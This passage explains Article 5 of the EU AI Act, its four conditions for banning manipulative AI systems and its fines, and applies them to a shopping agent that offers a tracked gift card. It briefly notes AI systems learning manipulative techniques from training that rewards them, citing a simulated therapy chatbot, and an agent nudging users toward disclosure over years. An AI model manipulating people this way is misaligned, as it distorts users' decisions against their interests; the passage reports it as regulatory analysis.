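Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems outright. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and fines, available since August of that year, can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban has several conditions, all of which must hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
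2. These have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate provision covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation.

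A company can break the rule without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect alone is enough. In its February 2025 guidelines, the Commission recognised that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from training on human feedback that rewards them. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chatbot is an example of the second.

The ban would probably not apply to an agent that handed out the tracked gift card first. The shoppers were shown accurate terms, and being linked to a few purchases is unlikely to count as significant harm. But the Act's recitals mention harm that accumulates over time, which could matter for an agent that nudges someone towards disclosure every day for years.

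The third condition would be hard to prove for any one person. A regulator could show that the starting card changed many shoppers' decisions. But a shopper who kept the tracked card could not show that it changed hers, because nobody saw what she would have done if she had started with the other card.
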